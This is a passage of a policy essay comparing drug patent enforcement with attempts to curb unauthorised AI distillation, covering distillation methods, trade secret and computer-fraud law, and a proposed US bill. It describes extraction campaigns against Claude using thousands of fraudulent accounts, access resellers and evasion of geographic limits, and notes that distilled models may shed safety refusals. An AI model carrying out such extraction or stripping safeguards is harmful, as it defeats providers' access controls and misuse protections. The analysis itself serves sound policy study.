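# What drug patent enforcement suggests about limiting the spread of AI capabilities through distillation

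## How drug patents and AI distillation work

Distillation is a method of training one AI model on the outputs of another. Developers call the stronger model the "teacher" and the model in training the "student". Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but the practice becomes contentious when the teacher belongs to someone else. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the American frontier laboratories (the companies that develop the most capable models), restrict customers from using their models' outputs to train competing models. Since early 2026 the leading American laboratories and the US government have been trying to stop Chinese developers from doing so anyway. The companies tend to call the practice an attack, and some politicians call it theft. "Unauthorised distillation" is a more neutral name for distillation that breaks the teacher's terms of use or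 access rules.

Drug companies have had a similar complaint for much longer. An originator, the company that develops a medicine, spends heavily to find out whether it works, and a generic maker then sells a copy with the same active ingredient for much less. For decades the governments of rich countries have used treaties, trade pressure and private contracts to try to keep such copies off the market, at home and abroad, until the patent runs out. The campaign against distillation has barely begun, but the drug record bears on whether laboratories or states can limit the transfer of AI capability abroad by distillation. It also bears on how trying to do so would affect safety coordination, the agreements and exchanges through which states or laboratories try to reduce dangers from AI.

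### Why a medicine costs much to develop and little to copy

A new medicine usually starts as a chemical compound that looks promising in the laboratory. Making a few grams of it is generally easier than finding out whether it is safe and works in patients. That requires testing it on a small group of volunteers, then on hundreds of patients, then often on thousands, over several years. Most candidates fail, and revenue from the few that succeed has to cover the cost of the rest.

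Generating this evidence is extremely expensive, as Buick (2019) explains in a doctoral thesis on the legal protection of test data, and regulators generally do not make the generic producer generate it again. The producer shows instead that its tablet delivers the same active ingredient into the blood at about the same rate and to about the same extent as the original. Regulators call this bioequivalence, and a study in a few dozen volunteers will often settle it. For everything else the regulator relies on the originator's trials. The generic maker therefore pays neither for the failures nor for the trials that succeeded. It needs the structure of the molecule, which is public, and chemists who can make it. (Biological medicines, which manufacturers grow in living cells, are a good deal harder to copy.)

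The legal scholar Syed, writing in the Yale Law Journal, distinguishes between the compound a drug developer produces and the clinical-trial data showing what it does in people. Syed argues that the data drives the economics of the whole industry. Patents protect it only indirectly, and Syed thinks regulators could protect it without patents by refusing, for a period, to let generic makers rely on the originator's data. This is a minority position, since many lawyers and economists see medicines as the industry that most needs patents. The distinction is useful whoever is right about the remedy, because a generic maker saves mostly the cost of finding out what the compound does in people.

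If several generic makers could start selling a drug the day after its approval, competition would push the price down towards the cost of manufacture. The company that developed it would never recover the cost of its trials, and a company that foresaw this would not run them. Governments therefore offer a period without competition to compensate for cost and risk (Kimball, Ragavan and Vegas, 2020, *Reconsidering the Rationale for the Duration of Data Exclusivity*), but they have to balance this reward against the affordability of the medicine.

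The pharmaceutical industry has argued for decades that protection must increase as development costs rise. Medicines Law & Policy's *Pharmaceutical patents and data exclusivity in an age of AI-driven drug discovery* (2025) argues that if AI makes drug discovery cheaper, quicker and less risky, the case for ever-longer protection weakens. The same reasoning would apply to AI laboratories that use the cost of their models to justify protection, so that protection should shrink if the cost falls.

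### What a patent gives, and what TRIPS requires

To get a patent, an inventor must publish the invention in enough detail for a skilled person to reproduce it. In return, the state gives the inventor the right, for a limited time, to stop others from making, using, selling or importing it. A patent on a drug does not entitle its owner to sell the drug, since that takes separate approval from a medicines regulator. To enforce the patent, the owner normally has to find the infringer and sue.

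Patents are also national. A company without a Brazilian patent cannot use its American patent to stop a factory in Brazil from making the drug and selling it locally, though it can still stop shipments to the United States. The company needs a right in each country where it wants to stop copying, and only that country's government can create one, so the spread of copies abroad is a diplomatic problem as well as a legal one.

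A drug patent normally lasts twenty years from the date of filing. Companies usually file before clinical trials, so much of that term passes before the first sale. The commercially important period is market exclusivity, which Durvasula and Ouellette define in *Beyond the Pharmaceutical Patent Arms Race* as the time a drug has without generic competition. They describe the American system as an arms race in which original manufacturers accumulate more and more patents on each drug and generic makers challenge those patents in court. The start of generic competition therefore depends on litigation as well as on patent expiry dates.

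Until the 1990s each country decided largely for itself whether to grant patents on medicines, and many did not. India, whose generic industry grew up under such a law, is the best-known example. TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's 1995 agreement setting minimum standards for intellectual property, removed most of that freedom. Patents remain national, but each member state must offer them in all fields of technology, on products as well as manufacturing processes, for at least twenty years from filing, and must provide courts in which owners can enforce them. Developing countries that had not previously patented medicines could wait until 2005, and the least developed countries have had longer. If one member believes another is breaking the rules, it can bring a case at the WTO, and if it wins and the other does not comply, it may eventually impose trade sanctions. Only governments are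 parties to these cases, not generic makers.

TRIPS also gives governments some discretion. A member may issue a compulsory licence, which permits the use of a patented invention without the owner's consent, normally for a royalty. Article 31 lets members issue these licences on any grounds they choose, provided they follow its procedure, according to a Boston University (2025) report. Members may also set their own rule on exhaustion, the principle that a patent owner loses control over the resale of an item after selling it. If a country's rule counts sales made abroad, traders can buy a genuine drug where it is cheaper and import it even if the patent owner objects. These provisions matter as much as the obligations, because poorer countries accepted an agreement that contained both.

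### Distillation, step by step

Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean, then all at Google, described distillation in a 2015 paper. They wanted a single small model that performed like an ensemble, a group of models whose answers are combined. Ensembles were accurate but, as Vinyals told Quanta Magazine, "incredibly cumbersome and expensive" to run in parallel. *The Law of Knowledge Distillation* (Lee, 2026) treats the 2015 paper as the origin of a technique now widely used to compress models and run them on modest hardware.

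They found the extra information they needed in the wrong answers. Suppose a teacher model looks at a photograph of a fox and assigns a probability of 0.90 to "fox", 0.09 to "dog" and almost nothing to "pizza". An ordinary training label says only that the picture shows a fox. The teacher's probabilities also indicate that foxes look rather like dogs and nothing like pizza. Hinton called this "dark knowledge". To pass it on, the developer trains the student to make the following quantity as small as possible:

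L = −Σ tᵢ log sᵢ

Here tᵢ is the teacher's probability for category i and sᵢ is the student's. An ordinary label sets every t except one to zero, so only the correct category contributes to the sum. When the teacher's probabilities are used instead, every category contributes, and the sum is smallest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. Each picture carries more information, so the student needs fewer of them. In 2019 the company Hugging Face released DistilBERT, a distilled version of a Google language model. According to eWeek's *AI Model Distillation Explained*, it had nearly half as many parameters, ran about 60% faster and kept roughly 97% of the original's performance on standard benchmarks.

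Outsiders who distill a commercial language model today usually get only its text, because many providers have stopped returning those probabilities. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, therefore suggests in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that "synthetic data" better describes the current practice, in which a developer trains a weaker model to predict a stronger model's outputs.

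The developer first needs prompts that exercise the abilities it wants, in sufficient number and variety, and these are harder to get than one might think. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai et al., 2026) therefore gives a distiller two separate budgets, one for distinct prompts and one for queries to the teacher. With more queries than prompts, the distiller can ask a question again whenever the first answer is wrong. With more prompts than queries, it has to choose which questions are worth paying for.

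Next, the developer sends the prompts to the teacher and stores the answers. It then filters them, discarding wrong answers, deleting repetitive passages and perhaps scoring the rest for quality. Libon and colleagues treat such local work as free because it happens on the developer's own computers, where the teacher's owner can't see it or charge for it. The owner can exercise any control it has only when selling the teacher's answers.

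Finally, the developer trains the student on the surviving pairs of prompts and answers. The student is normally a model that has already been through the long and costly first stage of training on a huge body of text, and the new examples adjust its parameters so that answers like the teacher's become more probable. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne, describes a November 2024 paper in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model, and ended up with 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B model. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that this approach appealed to developers short of computing power because they could use the result of one expensive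 query repeatedly.

Reasoning traces, the intermediate steps a model writes before its answer, are especially valuable for distillation because the student learns a way of breaking a problem down as well as the result. According to eWeek, Florian Tramèr, who studies machine-learning security at ETH Zurich, compared learning without the traces to doing maths homework from a book that prints only the final answers. Laboratories know this, and OpenAI and Anthropic now show customers summaries of their reasoning models' traces instead of the originals.

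Many developers add a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A teacher can write the tasks or grade the attempts without supplying any text for the student to imitate. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the company's own account of campaigns against its model Claude, describes both uses, including prompts that had Claude mark answers against a rubric. This complicates any rule that defines distillation as copying a model's answers, because a student can learn from a teacher's marks without being trained on any sentence the teacher wrote.

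### What the student receives

The student receives the teacher's behaviour but not its parameters, also called weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how a model behaves. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, puts the weights file of a leading model at several terabytes and calls the weights the companies' crown jewels. Somebody who steals that file has the model and can modify it at will, whereas a distiller never has access to the file. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, argues that "model theft" is therefore the wrong description, since the teacher remains a black box to the distiller. Wildeford, who takes a sterner view of the practice in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, likens the model's outputs to restaurant dishes that a rival tastes until it can cook something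 similar without ever seeing the recipe.

The drug comparison is already imperfect here, because a generic tablet contains the same molecule as the original, while a student model has different parameters from its teacher and often a different size and design. The prompts, the filtering and the student's own earlier training limit how closely it resembles the teacher. Distillation also doesn't supply everything else that went into producing the teacher. Toner lists algorithms, datasets and chips as the inputs to a frontier model and places distillation mainly under data, as a way to speed up or skip certain phases of development. Even people who agree on all of this dispute how much of the teacher's ability the student acquires.

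The student may also lack the teacher's safeguards, the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests. Anthropic thinks distilled models are unlikely to keep them. It has a commercial interest in the matter, but its view is plausible because a distiller who wants coding ability has no reason to collect examples of refusals. Sokhansanj regards the question as open and wants the US government's AI testing centre to study it.

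How a student model spreads depends on whether its developer publishes the weights. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and sells answers through a website or programming interface, while anyone can download and run an open-weight model. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) points out that keeping a model closed protects it only in part, since a rival can still question it and record the answers. Its example is Alpaca, which Stanford researchers built by training Meta's open-weight Llama on answers from an OpenAI system.

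Enforcement becomes much harder once the student's weights are published. While the student is closed, a court or government can at least try to act against the company selling access to it. After publication, there may be thousands of copies on private machines, none of which needs the teacher or the student's developer any longer. An AI laboratory therefore cannot limit the model's use by cutting off further supply, as a patent owner can by seizing the next shipment of a counterfeit drug.

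### How far the comparison with generic drugs goes

Others have already compared AI copying with generic drugs, most directly the venture investor Tunguz (2026), who wrote in March 2026 that AI was having its "generic drug moment". Tunguz compared the price of DeepSeek V3, a Chinese open-weight model, at $0.14 per million input tokens (the word fragments that companies count to measure usage), with $1.75 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and likened the two models to a supermarket's own-brand ibuprofen and Advil. Tunguz argued that drug companies spend billions and then have twenty years of patent protection, while AI copies arrive within weeks.

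The point about timing is a good one, but the point about price needs more care. Tunguz attributes the low Chinese prices to heavy subsidies from cloud companies as well as distillation, so the price gap does not measure how much copying saves. Prices per token are also harder to compare than prices per dose, because models use different numbers of tokens to reach an answer. Thompson (2026), in *Who’s Afraid of Chinese Models?*, observes that Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, costs $15 per million output tokens, compared with $30 for a leading rival, but reportedly uses so many more tokens that the advantage disappears. Finally, regulators check that generic ibuprofen is equivalent to the brand-name drug, but no public authority certifies that one model is equivalent to another, and matching benchmark scores are much weaker evidence than a bioequivalence study.

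A second comparison, about disclosure, comes from *Position* (2025), which proposes that frontier laboratories release small "analog" versions of their models for outside researchers. It cites the Hatch-Waxman Act, the 1984 American law on generic drugs, as a precedent for giving the public something useful while the owner keeps its commercial lead. This is a loose account of the Act, which mainly let generic makers rely on the originator's trials in exchange for extra protection for originators, and did not require companies to hand over their formulations. Still, the drug record can help assess the underlying idea that a legal regime can trade limited access for limited exclusivity.

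Neither Tunguz's comparison nor the *Position* paper's covers enforcement across borders. Extending the analogy to parallel imports, compulsory licences or pressure on foreign governments goes beyond what either proposed, so any faults in the extension should not count against them. The extension also needs a test that it can fail, because almost any two industries that complain about copying will look broadly similar. For each concept, the test is what made it work for medicines and whether that condition is present for AI models. For example, if a measure succeeded against generic drugs because every copy needed a regulator's approval, its success is not evidence that it would work for AI models that need no such approval.

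Copying a medicine is cheap because the molecule is public and the regulator lets the copier rely on somebody else's trials. Something similar holds for AI. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that most computing expenditure at AI laboratories goes on experiments, so a follower, like a generic maker, largely saves the cost of research. But the follower still needs a capable student model, and chips and engineers to train it. Distillation is therefore cheap for a developer that is already close behind, but not much help to one starting from nothing. Using the copy is also never close to free. Thompson's main point is that open weights spare the user the research bill but every answer still costs money to compute, whereas a tablet, once made, costs nothing more to run.

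The biggest difference between drugs and AI models is how much a short delay in copying matters. According to the policy analyst Dean Ball, whom Willison (2026) quotes, laboratories recoup a significant part of a frontier model's cost in the few months after its release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink. They then have to pay for the next model, and Garicano and Saa-Requejo, in *Three theses on AI value capture*, cite an estimate that training costs at the frontier have risen about 2.4 times a year since 2016. Delaying a generic drug by six months is a small gain for its originator, but delaying a distilled model by six months might cover most of the period in which the original model earns back its cost. A measure that copiers get around within a year would therefore count as a failure in the drug trade but could be good enough for a laboratory worried about revenue.

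A six-month delay would give a government time to prepare if it feared that a model could help somebody make a biological weapon, but the capability would still arrive. American AI laboratories usually argue for limiting distillation both to protect their income and to prevent this kind of misuse, and drug patents offer experience only with protecting income. Generic makers were selling medicine, and those who wanted to stop them were defending an income. Stopping them mainly hurt patients who could not afford the original drug.

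Trying to stop distillation may make cooperation on AI safety harder, because the two governments at odds over it, the US and China, are also the two whose agreement any serious safety arrangement would need. According to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, US Commerce Department officials complained about the collection of American models' outputs at meetings in Chengdu in July 2026. Chinese regulators defended distillation as a standard technique, said they were open to acting against actual theft of intellectual property, and made no concrete commitments. Toner, who supports measures against unauthorised distillation, warned the Senate that AI companies must not use intellectual property as a reason to withhold information that would help governments and the public understand the risks.

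## What the law protects in a drug and in a model

The Chinese regulators at Chengdu refused to treat distillation as theft, and whether they had a point depends on what an AI laboratory legally owns. The company that developed a drug can usually show what it owns by producing a patent. A laboratory has no such document for its model's abilities, so it has to build a claim from other kinds of law.

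### Five kinds of protection

Five kinds of law can protect a medicine, and people often group them together as "intellectual property". Patents are the best known. Trade secret law forbids obtaining confidential business information by improper means. For a fixed number of years, data exclusivity stops a regulator from relying on the original developer's trial data to approve a copy. Copyright forbids copying the expression in a work, such as its wording. A contract binds the parties to what they agreed.

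| Protection | In a medicine | In an AI model | Does it bind a foreign company that signed nothing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patent | The compound, its uses, ways of making it | A training method or system design | Yes, in each country where the owner holds a patent |
| Trade secret | Unpublished manufacturing know-how | Weights, training data, training methods | Only if it got the secret improperly, or knew or should have known that its supplier did |
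| Data exclusivity | Trial results in the regulator's files | Nothing at present | It binds the regulator, which must turn away every applicant that relies on the data |
| Copyright | The leaflet and packaging | Source code, but probably not the answers | Yes, in nearly every country |
| Contract | Licences and supply agreements | Terms of use | No |

Patents do little to protect a laboratory against distillation. It can patent a training method, but a distiller sees only the model's answers, and reading them doesn't use the method. Sokhansanj notes that the frontier laboratories have not claimed that distillation infringes their patents. The owner of a patented manufacturing process can't see inside a rival's factory, so Article 34 of the WTO's TRIPS agreement lets courts presume, in some circumstances, that an identical product came from the patented process unless the rival proves otherwise.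 A laboratory similarly can't see how a student model was trained, because the training happens on somebody else's computers. But a student model is not an identical product, so the presumption would not help even if the laboratory had a patent.

Copyright crosses borders more easily than a patent, since most countries protect one another's works without registration, but it is hard to find anything in distillation for it to protect. Article 9.2 of the *TRIPS Agreement*, as published by the Japan Patent Office, limits copyright to expression and excludes ideas, procedures, methods of operation and mathematical concepts. A distiller copies the teacher model's answers without seeing its code, and according to the Congressional Research Service, American courts have not recognised copyright in works without a human author. Fenwick's *DeepSeek, Model Distillation, and the Future of AI IP Protection*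 reports that the US Copyright Office heard arguments for changing the law to counter foreign distillation and rejected them.

Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* compares distillation with two American cases, *Sega v. Accolade* and *Sony v. Connectix*, in which courts allowed companies to analyse copyrighted software to learn how it worked. The court allowed this in the second case even though Connectix used what it learned to compete directly with Sony, selling a program that played PlayStation games on an ordinary computer.

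Laboratories have stated their objection to distillation most plainly in their contracts. Some terms forbid more than training competing models. Meta's licence for Llama, which *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025) reproduces, forbade using Llama's output to improve almost any other large language model. A laboratory can sue a customer who breaks such terms if it can identify the customer, but a company that never accepted the terms has not broken them.

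### Why a buyer may take a product apart

Trade secrets look more promising. Under Article 39.2 of TRIPS, information qualifies if it is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it so. The weights of a closed model easily meet these conditions. But the law protects the holder against dishonest acquisition and gives no general right to stop others from knowing the same thing. A rival may use the information if it discovers it independently or, generally, if it reverse engineers a product it bought lawfully. American federal law expressly excludes such reverse engineering from the "improper means" of getting a secret.

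Trade secret law allows reverse engineering partly because the buyer of a tablet owns it and owes its maker no duty of confidence. The rule also gives inventors a reason to seek patents. If trade secret law blocked reverse engineering, an inventor could keep an invention secret and have protection without publishing it or facing an expiry date.

Chemists can identify the active compound in most tablets, so companies that develop ordinary drugs rely on patents more than on secrecy. Much of the difficulty of copying a biological medicine lies in its manufacturing process, which a rival can't work out from the finished product. Companies can keep that know-how secret after the patents expire, so some scholars want governments to be able to compel its disclosure.

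A model that customers query over the internet does not fit either example neatly. Sarah Tishler, a litigator, describes two ways to see it in Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*. A competitor who pays for access and studies the answers looks like someone buying a product to see how it works. But the customer never gets the model itself, which the owner has chosen not to release, so distillation also looks like extracting something that was never for sale. Sokhansanj finds the first view more persuasive, because ordinary answers are available to anyone with an account and can hardly be secret. Sokhansanj would think differently if distillers were obtaining full reasoning traces that the laboratory hides, but sees no evidence of that.

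The best precedent for the laboratories is *Compulife v. Newman*, which a federal appeals court decided in 2020. The defendants used a bot to collect more than 43 million insurance quotes from a public website in four days. The court held that although each quote was public, collecting them on a scale no human could manage might still be improper, as aerial photography might be. Tishler thinks a court could easily extend this to distillation. Sokhansanj disagrees, because the insurance case involved a proprietary database and allegations of copied code. Sokhansanj's reading seems better, since the bot was reconstructing a database that already existed, whereas a model's answers do not exist until somebody asks for them.

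It is also unclear whether breaking the terms of use turns lawful reverse engineering into improper means. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) reports that courts have held it does not, while Beck Reed Riden treats the question as open for distillation. A lawsuit that the medical AI company OpenEvidence filed in February 2025 might have helped to answer it. OpenEvidence alleged that a Canadian rival had extracted information from its system through its public interface (Patently-O, *OpenEvidence v. Pathway*, 2025). It later dropped its trade secret and copyright claims, but its contract claims, which work only against a party to the agreement, survived a motion to dismiss (Steptoe, *Refining IP Strategy for AI Models*).

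A jury might treat a laboratory more favorably than the doctrine implies. Written Description's *Common Questions on AI and Trade Secrecy* (2025) describes an empirical study suggesting that judges and jurors are more willing to find misappropriation when the defendant used AI to do it.

### Data exclusivity, the nearest model

Data exclusivity temporarily takes away a generic maker's biggest saving, which is relying on the originator's trials. Suppose an originator wins approval for a drug in a country where it has no patent. A generic maker may lawfully manufacture the compound there, but until the exclusivity ends, the regulator must reject any application that relies on those trials. The generic maker can wait or pay for its own trials. American law gives a new chemical compound five years of this protection and a biological medicine twelve.

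TRIPS requires less, though how much less is disputed. Article 39.3 applies when a government requires undisclosed test data, produced with considerable effort, before approving a new chemical entity. The government must protect the data against "unfair commercial use", which the treaty does not define. A December 1990 draft would have barred regulators from relying on the data for a reasonable period, generally at least five years, according to slides from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property. The negotiators left that out, and no WTO panel has ruled on what the final text requires.

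The EU argued in 2001 that only a period of non-reliance on the data could satisfy the article, according to the Indian Pharmaceutical Alliance's *Data Protection vis a vis Data Exclusivity* (2010). *The Protection of Pharmaceutical Test Data* (2006) argues that a country need only prevent disclosure and misappropriation. *The 13th Round* takes a position between them, accepting that the article covers regulators' reliance on the data but noting that a country can still approve a generic by pointing to an approval abroad. The abandoned draft favours the narrower reading, because it contained wording for exclusivity that the negotiators did not adopt. Buick found that most significant pharmaceutical markets have since adopted data exclusivity, so the dispute matters less than it once did.

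Of the five kinds of protection, this is the closest to a ban on training on another company's outputs. It protects information that was expensive to produce, whether or not it contains an invention. It applies even to companies that never signed an agreement, but it expires, and it leaves them free to generate equivalent information themselves. A similar law for models might forbid training on a new model's outputs for its first year, which would cover most of the period when the laboratory earns back the model's cost.

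Data exclusivity works, though, because every generic has to pass through a regulator. The generic maker names the original drug in its application, so nobody has to discover the reliance or prove it. No authority approves AI models in this way, and a distiller has good reason to conceal its teacher model, so somebody would have to detect each breach of a similar rule and prove it in court. A government could require approval before a model went on sale, but it could not easily stop people from downloading open weights, and Beijing would decide whether to approve Chinese models sold in China.

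The justification for protecting a model's answers is also weaker. A drug company hands over its trial data because the state requires it, and the state owes it some protection in return. AI laboratories sell their models' answers by choice, and their customers post many of them online. Article 39.3 covers only undisclosed data, so even if it extended to models' answers, it would not protect the ones posted online.

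### Whether American law already forbids distillation

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, forbids accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding the access one has. Sokhansanj thinks it offers a better route than trade secret law, within limits. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read the Act as a rule about which parts of a system a person may enter, so a user with valid access does not generally break it by using that access for a forbidden purpose. An honest customer who trains a rival model therefore probably does not violate the Act, but a company that returns under a false name after the laboratory has cut it off might. In *United States v. Cuomo*, an appeals court upheld convictions of defendants who had entered other people's credentials on a public state website to extract protected records.

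Michelle Maldonado of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy institute, agrees in *The United States Needs a Strategic Response to Adversarial AI Distillation* that campaigns with thousands of fraudulent accounts probably break the Act, but she doubts that this is enough. Prosecutors can seldom reach people in China, even if they identify them. A trade secret suit would have to show that particular outputs produced particular abilities in the student model, and the outputs are not secret. The lawyer Michael Ng is more optimistic. He argues in Kobre & Kim's *Michael Ng featured in IAM Magazine on AI Distillation* (2026) that existing trade secret law gives laboratories usable tools even when their outputs are widely accessible.

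These writers disagree mainly about whether a law is useful when the defendant is abroad, and less about what the law forbids. A new American statute would not solve that problem by itself. Maldonado concedes that Chinese laboratories might accept sanctions as part of doing business. Sokhansanj prefers measures that don't depend on reaching a defendant abroad, such as letting laboratories share information about fraudulent accounts without breaching antitrust law.

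A Chinese distiller is easiest to sue in China, and Chinese courts have given one model some protection. On 31 March 2025 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court upheld a judgment for Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app, against a company whose photo app had copied its image-transformation model. National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025) reports that the court relied on Article 2 of the Anti-Unfair Competition Law and rejected copyright protection. China IP Law Update's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025* reports that the Supreme People's Court later included an AI model weights case in its list of typical cases. But Mondaq's *The Evolving China's Judicial Practice in Anti-Unfair Competition* explains that the Douyin defendant had used the model's structure and parameters directly. That resembles stealing weights more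 than training on a model's answers, so the case supports the distinction Chinese regulators drew at Chengdu.

### How H.R. 8283 defines an attack

The most developed attempt at a legal definition is in H.R. 8283, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), which would expose foreign distillers to export controls and sanctions. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 22 April 2026, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). In June, its sponsor proposed adding the same definition to another bill, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). H.R. 8283 had still not become law in mid-November, when Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) urged Congress to pass it.

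The bill defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to replicate, develop, train or improve another AI model. The querying must also meet at least one of three conditions:

- It circumvents access controls (technical, contractual or other), identity checks or geographic restrictions.
- It uses fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials.
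- It violates terms that specifically prohibit using the model's outputs or interactions to replicate, develop, train or improve another model.

Any one of these is enough. Officials may infer the purpose of the querying from circumstances such as its volume, pattern and timing, its focus on particular abilities, the coordinated use of several accounts, and its correlation with another model's development schedule. Training that complies with the owner's terms, or that the owner has expressly authorised, is excluded.

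The inference of purpose and Article 34 of TRIPS both address cases where the evidence is on the suspect's own premises. The inference is riskier than Article 34 because innocent benchmarking produces the same signs as distillation. Developers often send a rival's model large, structured batches of questions shortly before a release to check how their own model compares. Tishler asks how a laboratory could prove that the answers went into training and not into a benchmark. The bill does not list evidence that would rebut the inference.

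The third condition gives private contracts an unusual role. An "owner" under the bill needs no patent, copyright or trade secret in the model, because contractual rights to restrict access are enough. A laboratory could therefore widen or narrow the scope of a federal sanctions law by editing its terms of use. Maldonado supports the bill in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law* but objects to this because these terms differ between companies, change often and forbid much that is harmless. Maldonado would require both deliberate account fraud and a systematic effort to extract capabilities, and would explicitly protect open-source development, academic research and security testing.

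The bill also applies only to foreigners. Elon Musk testified in 2026 that his company xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models, but an American company cannot be an "entity of concern" under the bill. A company in any foreign country becomes one by carrying out an extraction attack. A separate House proposal, the AI Cyber Defense Act, would leave the definition of an attack to the National Institute of Standards and Technology. CyberScoop's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026) reports that the agency would first have to distinguish an attack from the ordinary sharing that open models depend on.

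### Four cases

If a company in Toronto buys access to an American model in its own name, saves the transcripts and trains a competing model on them, it has probably broken its contract but probably not computer fraud or trade secret law. It resembles a chemist who buys a tablet and analyses it. But under H.R. 8283, the breach of terms is enough to make the company an attacker, in the same category as one running thousands of false accounts. Maldonado's version would leave it out of that category.

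Next, a developer might collect transcripts that other people have posted on the open web. It has accepted no terms, and published answers are not secret. The bill's definition does not seem to cover this developer, because all three conditions concern "such querying" and the developer has not queried anything. That is reasonable for somebody who finds the transcripts by accident, but it leaves an obvious loophole, because a distiller could arrange for somebody else to publish them.

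A company that uses an access reseller (a business that sells access to users the developer does not serve) is in a worse position. If it sends its own prompts through the reseller's false accounts, it meets the first two conditions. If it buys a finished file of answers, the reseller did the querying, and the buyer's position is much less clear. The bill has a separate category for foreign businesses that knowingly supply accounts to evade location restrictions, but it does not mention the sale of stored answers. Trade secret law can reach a buyer who did not query the model, because a footnote to Article 39 covers third parties who knew, or were grossly negligent in not knowing, that somebody obtained the information through a breach of contract or confidence. This helps the developer only if the answers were secret.

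The last case is a start-up that distils an open-weight model whose developer had distilled an American one. H.R. 8283 protects only closed models, so it would apply to the developer's distillation but not the start-up's. Tishler asks whether the American rule against using secrets one had "reason to know" were stolen could apply to a start-up that builds on such a model. Tishler points out that the rule was designed for secrets passing between identifiable people and companies, not through weights that anyone can download.

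In a country where a drug patent is in force, the factory, the importer and the pharmacist all infringe it, whatever they signed and whoever supplied them. To get the same result for AI, a legislature would have to create a property right in model outputs that binds everyone who later handles them. Sokhansanj opposes such a right because it would give laboratories control over text they did not write.

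### The complaint that the laboratories do the same thing

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and much of the online reaction was mockery. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) discusses the accusation alongside Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors, which paid about $3,000 a book for roughly 500,000 books. American laboratories trained their models largely on writing they collected without permission. Critics say that if this counts as learning, so does training on Claude's answers.

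Laboratories and their supporters reply that they object to deception. Anthropic calls distillation a legitimate method and complains of false accounts and evaded restrictions. CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's senior technology official, praised legitimate distillation but condemned covert, industrial-scale campaigns when he accused the Chinese company Moonshot of distilling Fable in July 2026.

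The authors' case against Anthropic supports this distinction. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the judge found the training highly transformative, which favours treating it as fair use, and the liability came from downloading pirated copies. The same approach to distillation would allow a developer to train on answers it obtained honestly, but not to obtain them by fraud. The laboratories therefore have a good argument against customers who use false accounts, but almost none against the honest customer in Toronto.

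An experiment described by Beck Reed Riden weakens another reply, that a distiller copies a competitor's product while a language model only learns patterns from books. Researchers fine-tuned commercial models to expand plot summaries into prose, and the models then reproduced as much as 85–90% of some copyrighted books that were not in the fine-tuning material. Before this experiment, judges in two of the authors' cases had relied on the lack of evidence that the models reproduced the books.

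The national security argument does not depend on whether the laboratories behaved well. Representative George Whitesides, a sponsor of the AI Cyber Defense Act, told CyberScoop that every month of delay gives the United States time to build safeguards. A distilled model that could help somebody make a weapon would be equally dangerous whether or not the original model was trained on pirated novels. But this argument justifies only measures aimed at dangerous capabilities, not a general right to stop competitors from learning from a model's answers. If the laboratories claim that broader right, the complaint that they are being inconsistent is hard to dismiss.

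## Getting other states to enforce a right

An American ruling that training on a model's answers is unlawful would have no force in China. Drug companies had the same problem for most of the twentieth century, because patents are national and many governments saw no reason to help them. The companies eventually got most of those governments to grant and enforce drug patents, mainly through trade policy.

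### India allows copying

At independence, India had a British patent law from 1911 that covered medicines. In 1959 a judge, Rajagopala Ayyangar, reported to the government that foreigners held most Indian patents and seldom used them to manufacture anything in India. Parliament largely followed his advice in the Patents Act 1970, which took effect in 1972. Inventors could still patent a process for making a drug, for seven years at most, but not the drug itself.

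A process patent gives weak protection, since chemists can usually find a second route to a known molecule. An Indian company that found one could sell a new foreign drug without paying the originator. Foreign companies had about two-thirds of the Indian market around 1970 and perhaps a quarter by the early 2000s. Price controls and limits on foreign ownership also hurt them, so the patent law doesn't explain the whole decline.

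India broke no treaty by doing this, and richer countries had done much the same. Germany did not allow patents on drug products until 1968, Switzerland until the late 1970s and Spain until 1992. Chinese regulators are in a similar position when they defend distillation, because no treaty forbids it.

### Pressure, then a bargain

The United States first tried trade pressure. Section 301 of its Trade Act of 1974 lets the government investigate foreign practices it considers unfair and respond with tariffs. Congress extended it to intellectual property in the 1980s and added an annual review, known as Special 301, to identify the countries with the weakest protection.

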